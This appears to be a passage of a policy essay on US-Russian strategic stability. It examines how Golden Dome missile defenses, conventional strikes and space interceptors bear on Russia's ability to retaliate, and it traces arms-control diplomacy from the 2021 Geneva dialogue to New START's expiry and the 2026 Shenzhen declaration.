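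| Text | What strategic stability covers | What stays outside or apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2010 | First-strike incentives, warning time, smaller forces; alliances in one passage | Limits on American missile defenses |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2018 | Russian hopes of gaining from limited nuclear use or conventional aggression | Missile defense, in McDowell's reading |
| Nuclear and missile defense reviews, 2022 | Competition among three nuclear powers; the link between offense and defense | Limits on American missile defenses |
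| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Relations with Russia and the state of Eurasia | Golden Dome and the nuclear deterrent, which appear in another section |
| National Defense Strategy, 2026 | Military contacts with China | Russia's arsenal; Golden Dome |

A text devoted to nuclear policy might have settled the question, but in March 2026 a Pentagon official told Congress that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a full posture review (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). Under Secretary Elbridge Colby, who co-edited the 2013 volume in which Ford's chapter appeared, leads the review. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reported that the review was still unfinished in early August and that Colby wanted to put less weight on "damage limitation", the long-standing requirement to be able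 to launch a massive nuclear attack to reduce the damage an enemy could do.

This change would serve the 1990 aims directly, because damage limitation depends on counterforce. Colby also wants the president to have more limited nuclear options for regional crises. The Arms Control Association (2026) sees the combination as both a turn toward fighting with tactical nuclear weapons and a possible way to avoid a strategic arms race with Russia and China. So the review might weaken the incentive for a large first strike but strengthen the incentive for a small one, and both incentives count under the narrow definition.

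### What homeland defense is for

Washington could exclude its missile defenses from negotiations and still claim to respect Russia's ability to retaliate because the defenses had a limited purpose. George W. Bush had justified them by the danger from small hostile states, and the Obama administration also said they were for limited attacks and could not handle a large Russian or Chinese one. In December 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its 1999 missile defense policy. But three years later it specified that the United States would rely on nuclear deterrence against the larger and more sophisticated arsenals of its main rivals. The missile defense reviews of 2019 and 2022 set out the same policy.

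The first important challenge came in October 2023, when the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group appointed by Congress, recommended homeland defenses able to deter and defeat "coercive attacks" by Russia and China. A coercive attack would use a few missiles to frighten the United States out of defending an ally, while keeping most of the attacker's force in reserve. If such a strike looked likely to fail, Moscow or Beijing would have less reason to threaten one. This is a good argument under the narrow definition, but the same interceptors could also be used against any missiles that survived an American first strike.

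President Trump went much further on January 27, 2025, in an executive order on an "Iron Dome for America", later renamed Golden Dome. He complained that American policy since the end of the ABM Treaty had aimed only to stay ahead of hostile small states and of accidental or unauthorized launches. His order set out to defend the country's people and critical infrastructure against any foreign aerial attack, including one by a "peer" adversary. Later texts kept this ambition. The National Security Strategy lists Golden Dome with the nuclear deterrent among the things the country wants, and the Pentagon's strategy calls for ways to "cost-effectively defeat large missile barrages".

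The order also set the aim of guaranteeing America's own second-strike capability, which applies the narrow definition to one side only. Interceptors that protect missile silos help a country to retaliate, which is the kind of survivability the 1990 statement called for, while interceptors that protect cities reduce the other side's ability to retaliate. Trump ordered both and did not discuss how a working defense of cities would affect Russian or Chinese confidence in their ability to retaliate.

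CSIS complains in *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* that the administration has largely ignored the commission's sense of urgency. On homeland defense, at least, the order went well beyond what the commission had asked for.

### How much narrowing there was

Washington kept the 1990 criteria of survivability and removing first-strike incentives. It still occasionally acknowledged the relationship between offense and defense, most clearly in New START and in 2022, but no longer treated it as a reason to accept limits. The claim that the US definition narrowed is accurate for these criteria but not for how American officials used the term, since they applied it to alliances in 2010, conventional aggression in 2018 and a continent in 2025.

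The broad American uses of the term have mattered less in negotiations than the Russian ones. Lavrov made the items on his list conditions for further nuclear cuts, while the United States attached no comparable demands to its phrases about alliances and Eurasia, which look more like careless drafting than a rival doctrine.

The change in missile defense is more serious, because the United States now intends to stop attacks by its peers. From Clinton's talking points in 2000 to the 2022 Missile Defense Review, American officials reassured Moscow that US homeland defenses were too small to threaten Russian retaliation. They accepted the Russian standard that defenses should not threaten retaliation, and disputed only whether US defenses did so. The United States can no longer make that argument in the same form. It can only argue that its goal is out of reach or that Russia will always find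 ways to get through.

The 2025 strategy moved closer to Russia's position on political issues. It tied strategic stability to a settlement in Ukraine and, in the same list of priorities for Europe, called for an end to "the perception" of NATO as "a perpetually expanding alliance". American and Russian officials were using the term more similarly than at any time since 2010, while their missile defense policies moved further apart.

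## Whether the disputed weapons could block Russian retaliation

Under the narrow definition, missile defenses, conventional precision weapons and space systems matter only if they could help an attacker escape unacceptable retaliation. That depends on how many Russian warheads would survive a first strike and how many of the survivors American defenses could stop. With the forces of 2026, an attacker probably could not escape such retaliation, but the outcome is much harder to estimate for the 2040s.

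### Interceptors and warheads

*U.S. Homeland Missile Defense, Great Power Competition, and Arms Control* (Krivolapov, 2025), a Russian analysis, projected the missile defenses the United States might have by about 2030. The Next Generation Interceptor would replace the 44 interceptors now in silos, and 40 more would go into new silos in Alaska and New York State, for a total of 84. The paper assumed that each would carry three kill vehicles, the small craft that steer into a warhead and destroy it by collision, which makes 252 kill vehicles. Navy ships would have about 100 smaller interceptors, the SM-3 Block IIA, bringing the total to about 350.

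| | Krivolapov's figures | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in silos | 84 | 44 |
| Kill vehicles on each | 3 | 1 |
| SM-3 Block IIA interceptors | 100 | No reliable public figure |
| Russian warheads on land-based missiles | 872 | 892 |
| Russian warheads on submarine missiles | 640 | 704 |
| Total Russian missile warheads | 1,512 | 1,596 |

The Russian figures for 2026 come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The table leaves out the paper's count of about 200 warheads at bomber bases because these interceptors are designed to stop ballistic missiles.

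The American projection now looks too high. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* lists 44 interceptors in silos. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found in 2024 that the Missile Defense Agency had not addressed significant risks in the new interceptor. The first of these interceptors were due in 2028, but Defense Daily's *MDA’s Next-Gen Interceptor And First Hypersonic Defense Systems Already Running Late* reports that the agency's director has since confirmed a delay. Krivolapov himself notes that nobody has tested an interceptor with several kill vehicles. Even if the design works, kill vehicles on the same rocket can reach only targets that are fairly close together.

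The Navy has also been using up its SM-3s. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* estimates that the United States fired about 80 during the 12-day war of June 2025, and EurAsian Times (2026) reported that the longer war with Iran in 2026 used 64 percent of the stock. Neither figure separates the Block IIA from older versions. The Pentagon requested 136 new Block IIAs in its 2027 budget, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon More Than Doubles Funding For Missile Defense Interceptors In 2027 Request*, so Krivolapov's figure of 100 may still prove about right for 2030.

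### After a first strike

The weapons in a full Russian attack would outnumber even the projected interceptors by more than four to one. Russia would find it harder to overwhelm the defenses in the scenario described in the Russian-Chinese statement of 2025, where they would face only the weapons that survived a first strike.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of Krivolapov's 1,512 warheads survive. About 302 warheads would then face 350 interceptors. Krivolapov notes that destroying one warhead may take up to four interceptors, and the American talking points of 2000 implied a similar ratio. At four interceptors per warhead, the defense could engage only about 87 warheads, leaving about 215 unopposed.

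The result is very sensitive to the survival rate. The next table uses the 2026 total of 1,596 warheads to show how many no interceptor would engage at different survival rates.

| Share surviving | Warheads surviving | 350 interceptors, one per warhead | 350 interceptors, four per warhead | Today's 44 in silos, four per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| 10% | 160 | 0 | 73 | 149 |
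| 20% | 319 | 0 | 232 | 308 |
| 40% | 638 | 288 | 551 | 627 |

If the projected defense fired four interceptors at each warhead, it could engage every surviving warhead only if fewer than about 5.5 percent survived. Firing one at each would raise the limit to about 22 percent, but any miss would then result in a nuclear explosion.

A defender could fire fewer than four interceptors at each warhead and so engage more warheads. Suppose each interceptor independently has an even chance of success. If the defender fires four at each of 87 warheads, about 220 of the 302 get through. If it spreads the 350 interceptors over all 302 warheads, about 139 get through, which would still be unacceptable by any standard.

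### Submarines, quick launch and decoys

Submarines alone could account for a 20 percent survival rate. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 13 missile submarines and enough warheads to arm 11 of them with about 64 each. Five submarines at sea would carry 320 warheads, a fifth of the total. Two would carry 128, more than the 87 that the projected defense could engage using four interceptors per warhead. If only one submarine were at sea and nothing else survived, the defense could engage all of that submarine's warheads.

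Russia's ability to retaliate is therefore most vulnerable when relations seem calm, because a surprise attack might catch most submarines in port and most mobile launchers in their garrisons. American attack submarines would also hunt the submarines at sea. But an attacker would have to do very well against every part of the force at once. Russia has about 180 mobile launchers for its Yars missile, which carries three warheads. If two submarines and a tenth of these launchers survived, together they would carry about 182 warheads, 95 of which would be unopposed.

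Russia could also fire before the attack arrived. Its missiles in silos and on submarines are ready to launch within minutes, and those in silos carry roughly 330 warheads. If Russia launched the silo missiles on warning, the attacker would hit empty silos, and its missile defense would face those warheads as well as the ones that survived the attack. Launching on warning makes a disarming strike much less promising, but it brings back the risk of launching on a false alarm.

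Decoys can be light and inexpensive because most interceptors hit their targets in space, where there is no air to slow a light object. A balloon, for example, can travel alongside a warhead for most of the flight. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the old SS-18 has room for 14 objects but probably carries at most ten warheads, with decoys in the other places. Suppose each of the 302 surviving warheads had one decoy that American sensors could not tell apart from it. Then 350 interceptors, fired one per object, would engage about 175 real warheads and leave about 127 unopposed.

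There is little public evidence of how well American sensors can pick out decoys. In November 2020, the Navy tested the SM-3 Block IIA against an intercontinental-type target that had one warhead and no decoys. The SM-3 works only above the atmosphere, so it could not stop an Avangard during its glide.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russian officials worry about the combination of American long-range conventional strike weapons and missile defense. The worry about conventional strikes is more realistic for some targets than for others.

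Silos are the hardest target for conventional weapons, because a conventional warhead has to hit the silo itself and even then might not break the cover. The number of missiles is less of an obstacle. Russia has about 125 silos, and an American cruise missile submarine can carry up to 154 Tomahawks, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, so two submarines could in theory send two missiles at each silo. But Tomahawks are slower than airliners, and some silo fields are deep in Siberia, so Russia would have time to see the attack coming. Its published policy lists a mass launch of cruise missiles across its border among the conditions for nuclear use. The United States also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran in 2026, which left fewer for other uses.

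Bombers are much easier to destroy. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed an estimated seven Russian Tu-95 strategic bombers at their bases, where they were vulnerable much like the American bombers Wohlstetter studied in the 1950s. The loss did little to reduce Russia's ability to retaliate, because bombers account for only about a ninth of its deployed strategic warheads, but it showed that cheap conventional weapons can damage a strategic nuclear force.

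Mobile launchers are also soft targets, but they are hard to find. If a launcher moves at 30 kilometers an hour and a weapon takes half an hour to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 15 kilometers of its last known position, an area of about 700 square kilometers. A single satellite photograph is therefore of little use. A network that tracks the launcher continuously and sends its position to the weapon in flight would remove most of the protection that movement provides.

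The Pentagon is working on part of such a network. Krivolapov describes a planned constellation of small satellites in seven layers, one of which, the Custody Layer, has sensors to track mobile launchers so that the United States can attack them before they fire. If this tracking worked, it would matter more than a few dozen extra interceptors, because it would lower the survival rate on which the calculation depends. Russia is already preparing countermeasures. It has given a truck-mounted laser, Peresvet, to at least five of its mobile missile divisions to cover their movements, possibly by blinding satellites. The commander of its missile forces has also spoken of a future mobile missile that would be harder to detect.

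Command posts would take fewer weapons to destroy than any other target. If no one can give the order to fire, intact missiles are useless. Kristensen and colleagues report that only three Russian officials are thought to have the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch, and that Putin's order needs a second signature. But Russia has prepared for losing its command posts. Its Sirena-M missiles carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, to send launch codes to the rest of the force if other links fail.

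A chapter on Russian military thinking that Carnegie published in about 2017 concluded that the United States had neither the technology nor the plans to wage this kind of non-nuclear war against Russia. It argued that the danger lies in "entanglement". In a conventional war, American forces might hit radars, satellites or bases that also serve Russia's nuclear forces, and Moscow might mistake those attacks for the start of a disarming strike. Hypersonic gliders would make such mistakes more likely because ground radars would detect them too late to confirm an attack, so Russia would have to decide on satellite warning alone.

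This is a good reason to count conventional strike within the narrow definition even if it cannot disarm Russia.

### Interceptors in orbit

The interceptors in silos and on ships have to hit warheads among decoys after a missile has released both. Golden Dome is supposed to add interceptors in orbit that would hit the missile while its engines were still burning. The missile is bright and easy to see then, and a single hit can destroy ten warheads along with their decoys.

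But a missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to orbit a few hundred kilometers above the earth to reach the missile in time. At that height it cannot stay over one place, so most of the interceptors are always too far away to help.

Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many interceptors it would take to cover 34 silos at Dombarovsky, where Russia plans to deploy its new heavy missile, the Sarmat:

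1. The missile burns for 245 seconds and takes another 100 seconds or so to release its warheads, which gives the defense 345 seconds.
2. Detecting the launch and deciding to fire takes 30 seconds, which leaves 315.
3. At 4 kilometers per second, the interceptor covers 1,260 kilometers in that time.
4. At any moment, only about one in 78 interceptors is close enough, so having one available for each of the 34 missiles requires about 2,650 in orbit.

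That is far fewer than the roughly 10,500 satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network. But the model's assumptions favor the defense, because most of the warheads would already have left the missile by the end of the 345 seconds. If the interceptors had to arrive before the engines stopped, the same formula would give about 5,500. If Russia built a missile that burned for only 100 seconds, the number would rise to about 41,000. In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin thought such a missile was possible and would be only 5 percent heavier. A constellation of this design would also miss most submarine launches from the Barents Sea, which is roughly 1,500 kilometers north of the area it covers.

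Lair and colleagues estimated that the 2,650 interceptors would cost $11.4 billion, plus $2.3 billion a year for replacements, because satellites in such low orbits last about five years. They assumed each interceptor would cost $1.3 million, which they consider unlikely. The Congressional Budget Office used an average of $22 million per satellite. At that price, the same constellation would cost about $58 billion.

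The CBO modeled its own system because the Pentagon had not published a design. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, that system would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to fire two shots at each of ten missiles launched together. The interceptors would cost $743 billion over 20 years, out of $1.191 trillion for the whole defense. Breaking Defense reported that the system could fully engage a small Russian or Chinese attack, but the CBO expected that Russia could overwhelm it with its existing forces. According to a 2026 Defense One article, stopping a full Russian attack would take hundreds of thousands of satellites. The estimates differ widely because they allow the interceptors different amounts of time, but none of them supports a nationwide shield against Russia.

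The program is more modest than Trump's order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that its head, General Michael Guetlein, described two stages in September 2026. By 2028, the Pentagon would connect existing systems to protect against small hostile states and a surprise attack on American leaders. Newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. Twelve companies had passed ground tests of components for orbiting interceptors by August, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein had told Congress the interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable.

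Golden Dome already has funding problems. In November, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee had sharply cut the $17 billion request and warned that the program depended too much on special budget bills. The program's deputy director said that same week that work was continuing with money from 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). A former Pentagon official doubted that the program would survive Trump's presidency (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

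### The Russian disagreement

Russian experts disagree about whether American missile defenses threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Krivolapov names Esin and Rogov among those who think uncontrolled growth of the defenses will drive an arms race and who want to limit that growth. Dvorkin and Mizin think the defenses do not endanger strategic stability because they could not stop a massive Russian strike even in the long term. Savelyev expects the defenses to stay limited and considers that stabilizing.

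Savelyev (2023), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, calls the whole scenario of a surprise strike followed by interception "far-fetched". He argues that the United States could not prepare such an attack unnoticed, especially during a crisis, and that Russia would respond by sending submarines to sea and dispersing its bombers. He also argues that no American president could count on a perfect defense, when a single warhead on Washington would be a catastrophe.

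Savelyev's second point is very strong, and the calculations above support it. The first is weaker because it assumes that Russia would notice the preparations and interpret them correctly, and that its own dispersal would not alarm Washington. He also concedes that the argument works only if leaders are reasonable and unwilling to commit suicide, but stability theory was partly about what reasonable leaders might do when unsure whether the other side was reasonable.

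Krivolapov agrees that the defenses could not stop a massive strike but thinks they might stop a limited one. He doubts this would calm a crisis. If Russia was determined to pressure the United States, it might attack anyway, or wait and assemble a strike large enough to get through. In his view, missile defense stabilizes only when the defender is confident it can keep the damage acceptable and the attacker is confident it can still inflict enough damage. Two large nuclear powers would find it almost impossible to meet both conditions at once.

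### Growth over decades

The best reply to Savelyev and Dvorkin is that Russia has to plan for defenses that do not exist yet. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long seen American missile defense as "a real future risk" to their ability to retaliate. Russia still relies on about 40 SS-18 missiles of a version it first deployed in 1988, and its newest missile submarines have taken an average of eight years each to build. So the forces it orders now may have to face the American defenses of the 2050s.

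At four interceptors per warhead, the United States would need about 1,280 interceptors to engage 319 surviving warheads, nearly four times Krivolapov's projection. A force that size would be hard to build quickly or in secret. But if better tracking of mobile launchers and submarines reduced the survival rate to 5 percent, 350 interceptors would be enough to engage all the surviving warheads. Neither missile defenses nor tracking would have to improve dramatically if both improved together, and progress in sensors and software is harder for outsiders to measure than the number of silos.

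Russia can expand its forces too, and in some respects faster. It has about 810 strategic warheads in storage and could load more onto its submarines within months, although changing the loads on its land-based missiles would take years. Over decades, it could build missiles that burn faster or give each warhead its own small engine, so that the warheads spread out before an orbiting interceptor could catch them together. The possibility of US expansion therefore gives Moscow good reason to want limits and keep some forces in reserve, but it does not show that the United States is likely to win the competition.

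Some Russian responses could do more harm than the defenses. Lair and colleagues consider faster missiles and extra warheads fairly harmless to stability, but not weapons hidden in orbit or attacks on satellites. American officials say Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. A single nuclear explosion there could disable much of an interceptor constellation and many other satellites, possibly including some that would warn the United States or Russia of a nuclear attack.

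## From the 2021 dialogue to the end of New START

Joe Biden became president in January 2021 and agreed with Putin to extend New START for five years, two days before it would have expired. The extension gave the two governments until February 2026 to decide what should replace the treaty. They talked for less than a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, and nothing had replaced the treaty when it expired.

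### The Geneva statement

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on June 16, 2021, and issued a joint statement on strategic stability of about 140 words, less than a quarter the length of the 1990 text. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (2021) uses the term "strategic stability" in its body only to name the talks it announced, an "integrated bilateral Strategic Stability Dialogue". The presidents gave no criteria for a stable force. They wanted predictability, a lower risk of armed conflict and a smaller threat of nuclear war, and they repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one.

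The two sides called the dialogue "integrated" but disagreed about its agenda. A week before the summit, Lavrov had said that the talks must cover anything that affects strategic stability, including non-nuclear and defensive weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the subject as "the very complex set of nuclear arms issues" and said the two sides would decide later whether to add space or cyberspace. *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports both officials' remarks.

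The first round took place on July 28, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* (2021). At the second, in Geneva on September 30, the delegations set up two working groups, whose names appear in Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*:

- the Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control;
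- the Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects.

The Trump administration's 2020 working groups had covered warheads and doctrine, verification, and space. The 2021 groups had vaguer names, and the vagueness of the second was useful. In a group on "capabilities with strategic effects", the Americans could raise Russia's tactical nuclear weapons and the Russians could raise American cruise missiles and interceptors, without either side having to accept the other's definition of strategic stability.

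### The security equation

Russia's negotiating position was the *security equation*, under which the two sides would consider offensive and defensive, nuclear and non-nuclear strategic weapons together. The fullest official account is *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov’s opening remarks at a briefing* (Ryabkov, 2021). Ryabkov wanted to consider every offensive system, including conventional precision weapons, that could take part in a first counterforce strike meant to neutralize or weaken the other side's deterrent. He said there was no alternative to taking defensive weapons, meaning missile defenses, into account. He also wanted common approaches to preventing an arms race in space.

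These weapons are grouped together because one can substitute for another. Stefanovich points out that if the United States can destroy some strategic targets in Russia with conventional missiles, it can reserve its nuclear warheads for the rest. A treaty that capped only nuclear warheads would then omit part of the force Russia faced. He also describes the American concept of "left of launch", which means destroying missiles before they take off so that interceptors have fewer to stop. The Russian general staff translates it as "prestart intercept" and treats it as part of missile defense.

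All of this fits the narrow definition. Ryabkov did not mention NATO's enlargement, information operations or imbalances in conventional armies. In early 2021, Moscow was asking for something much closer to the 1990 criteria than its 2016 statement with China was. But he used the open-ended phrase "all factors significant for strategic stability", and he did not suggest how many warheads an interceptor or cruise missile should count for.

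The American list differed from Russia's. Bugos reported that in September 2021 Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins named three US aims: to keep New START's limits, to limit new kinds of intercontinental nuclear delivery systems, and to cover all nuclear warheads, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out. The new systems included Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

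| Subject | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | Resisted putting it on the table | Had to be included |
| Conventional precision weapons | Not among the stated aims | Included if usable in a counterforce strike |
| New Russian delivery systems | Limit them | Not singled out |
| Warheads | All of them, stored and shorter-range ones included | Only deployed ones |
| Missiles once banned by the INF Treaty | Discuss what follows the treaty | Verifiable moratorium on deployment |
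| Other countries | China | Britain and France, if China joined |

The disagreement over warheads was nearly as awkward as the one over missile defense, though it gets less attention. Russia has many more shorter-range nuclear weapons than the United States and keeps most of their warheads in storage. If only deployed warheads counted, as Ryabkov proposed, most of these weapons would stay outside any agreement. He argued that deployed warheads pose the biggest operational threat. That is true for a surprise attack but less true over months, because both sides also have warheads in storage.

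A package of linked agreements might have offered a way around the missile defense problem. Ryabkov was prepared to accept one in place of a single treaty, possibly with some agreements that were not legally binding. Stefanovich suggests that missile defense could go into the "softer" part of such a package, since the United States is unlikely to accept legal limits on it. Moscow probably would not have settled for that, because it had turned down political assurances about the European interceptors ten years earlier.

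The two sides made little progress in the 2021 dialogue. In an article that winter, Ryabkov wrote that the two meetings had mainly dealt with the dialogue's "default settings" and structure. He called the atmosphere professional and the American ideas "somewhat immature", because Biden's officials were still reviewing their nuclear policy. He found "only a few points of convergence".

### The draft treaties of December 2021

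On December 15, 2021, with Russian troops gathering near Ukraine, Moscow gave the United States two draft agreements, one for Washington and one for all of NATO. It published them two days later. MEMRI's *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022) reprints both. In the first, the United States would undertake to:

- prevent NATO from expanding further east and refuse membership to former Soviet states;
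- set up no bases in former Soviet states outside NATO, and develop no bilateral military cooperation with them;
- keep ground-launched intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles out of other countries;
- bring home all nuclear weapons deployed abroad and eliminate the infrastructure for them.

Under the second draft, NATO would admit no new members, and the countries that belonged to it in May 1997 would withdraw any forces they had since placed in other European states.

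Some of these terms have a basis in the narrow definition. Missiles in Eastern Europe could reach Russian command posts within minutes, and the NATO draft would also have banned Russian missiles within range of NATO countries. The other obligations were lopsided. Russia kept its nuclear weapons on its own territory in 2021, so only the United States would have had any to bring home. (In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station some in Belarus.) The restriction on threatening deployments exempted each party's own territory, so it would not have applied to the Russian army on Ukraine's border.

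Neither draft mentions missile defense, strategic warheads or New START, although Ryabkov had told Washington all year that missile defense was an unavoidable subject. Moscow covered those subjects in a separate working paper on the components of the security equation, which it sent on December 17. It thus had two agendas, one about whether Russia could retaliate and the other about who could join NATO and where the alliance could put its troops.

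Chatham House's *Russian treaty proposals hark back to post-Cold War era* (2021) objected to Russia presenting a draft treaty before any negotiation. It argued that such a draft is closer to a wish list and often paralyzes the talks, because the country that wrote it finds it hard to move away from the wording. That is a reasonable general point, but better drafting would not have helped much here, because the United States and NATO were not going to close the alliance to Ukraine however the treaty was worded.

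Washington and NATO replied in writing on January 26, 2022, and the Spanish newspaper *El País* published leaked copies a week later. They rejected Russia's core demands but offered talks on disarmament and confidence-building, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S., NATO Offer Security Dialogue in Leaked Response to Russia* (2022). The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022) reports that the United States was willing to discuss limits on ground-based intermediate-range missiles and a mutual promise to keep offensive ground-launched missiles and permanent combat forces out of Ukraine. It would also discuss letting Russia confirm that the interceptor sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. It proposed to begin work at once on a successor to New START that would cover all nuclear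 warheads.

This was a serious offer by the standards of the previous decade, and Moscow partly admitted it. In its February 17 reply, *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry noted that Washington had finally recognized several Russian proposals as reasonable. The ministry was open to a version of the inspection exchange and saw room for agreement on bomber flights near each other's borders, but it refused to take these up separately. It called the proposals a "package deal", to be considered "in its entirety, not item by item", and said that no arms control measure could last without an agreement that NATO would stop harming Russia's security. A year earlier, Ryabkov had used the word "package" for a flexible set of agreements, but the ministry now used it for a set that had to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

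The ministry also accused Washington of breaking the Geneva understanding by trying to formalize an approach "focused exclusively on nuclear weapons". This was a fair description of the American plan for a successor to New START, but Washington also offered talks on conventional forces and missiles in its reply. The Geneva statement doesn't establish whether Washington broke the understanding, because the two countries promised an "integrated" dialogue without specifying which issues it would combine.

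In the same document, the ministry denied that Russia was planning to invade Ukraine. Russia invaded a week later, on February 24, and the United States suspended the dialogue, which had lasted eight months. Biden had predicted in Geneva that the two sides would know within six months to a year whether they had "a strategic dialogue that matters".

### The suspension of New START

New START kept operating for a year after the invasion, though in weakened form. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from traveling, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission.

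On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He complained that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while asking to inspect its nuclear sites, that it had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and that nobody was counting British and French weapons. The complaint about the bases fits the narrow definition of strategic stability, since those bombers are part of Russia's nuclear force. His central complaint, about strategic defeat, falls outside that definition because it concerns the outcome of a conventional war in Ukraine.

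New START allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice but has no clause on suspension, and Washington called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data and the United States responded in kind, but both said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Each then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance.

In June 2023 Sullivan offered to discuss nuclear arms control without preconditions and apart from other disputes. Russia refused, and Lavrov said in January 2024 that it could not separate strategic stability from Western support for Ukraine. The case for such talks depended on which definition was used. Under the narrow definition, the two countries needed limits and inspections more in 2023 than in 2021, because the war had made a crisis between them more likely. But American weapons for Ukraine were themselves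 a breach of strategic stability under the broad definition, so talks that ignored them would not address the problem.

Russia may have used the broad definition as an excuse. It wanted the United States to stop arming Ukraine, and arms control was one of the few things it could withhold. The United States has also linked arms control to other disputes. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay the SALT II arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Washington suspended the dialogue in 2022. But by mid-2023 Washington wanted to resume and Moscow did not, although the two presidents had said at Geneva that their countries could make progress "even in periods of tension".

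### The offer of September 2025 and the expiry

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired, provided that the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the existing balance. He singled out American plans for space-based interceptors as a possible example. The offer did not restore inspections or data exchanges.

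The proposal also did not require any change in American policy on Ukraine, making it the narrowest Russian proposal since the invasion. Its weakness was the condition about the balance, because Putin would have judged what upset it, and Trump had already ordered Golden Dome, with its interceptors in orbit. A Russian official restated the principle in 2025 at a debate on strategic stability at the Valdai Club, a Moscow forum. According to TASS, he said that Russia's deterrent fully guaranteed its security against current American missile defense programs, and that Moscow had repeatedly urged Washington not to cut the link between offense and defense. Putin had taken the same position in 2001, when he called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but not a threat.

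Trump told reporters in October that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it. One argument for accepting was that a one-year mutual promise would have few drawbacks and would keep either country from loading stored warheads onto its missiles. But the United States would have been accepting limits it could not verify by inspection, from a government that had suspended the treaty containing them, while China's arsenal kept growing without any limit. Trump preferred a new and better agreement that included China. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described this preference in its headline with a play on the proverb, calling the American "better" the enemy of the good.

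New START expired on February 5, 2026. This left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

### Conditions for talks in 2026

For most of 2026, the two governments discussed whether to hold a dialogue on strategic stability. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026) reported in June that Ryabkov had noticed signals from Washington that it might discuss some aspects of strategic stability, possibly with Russia alone. But he said that no dialogue was under way and that one would first require noticeable shifts in American policy toward Russia, which he did not see. He also said that Britain and France would have to take part in any talks. On September 7, the Foreign Ministry repeated that conditions were not yet favorable for a substantive dialogue, according to Vedomosti's *МИД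 России* (2026).

Later that month, Fenin (2026) reported a more specific objection in *Атомный разрыв*, an *Izvestia* article. The Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov had warned that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered the prospects for talks on a successor to New START.

The two objections call for different remedies. Washington could answer Gatilov's with limits on orbital weapons, an exchange of information or a test ban, and the two sides could argue about numbers, as they did over theater defenses in the 1990s. It is much harder to know what would satisfy Ryabkov, because he did not define the policy shift he wanted, and only Moscow could decide when it had happened.

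### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, for about 90 minutes on November 19, 2026. Xinhua published the full text of their declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In its opening paragraph, the three leaders "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". The declaration defines neither term. Its four numbered points cover reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum products, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war.

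The Russian text published by the Kremlin is slightly weaker. In the sentence that RIA Novosti's *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026) quotes, the leaders "expressed commitment" to maintaining the two things. It does not define them either.

| Washington, June 1990 | Geneva, June 2021 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove incentives for a nuclear first strike | No mention | No mention |
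| Improve survivability | No mention | No mention |
| Put fewer warheads on each delivery vehicle | No mention | No mention |
| Establish an appropriate relationship between offenses and defenses | No mention | No mention |
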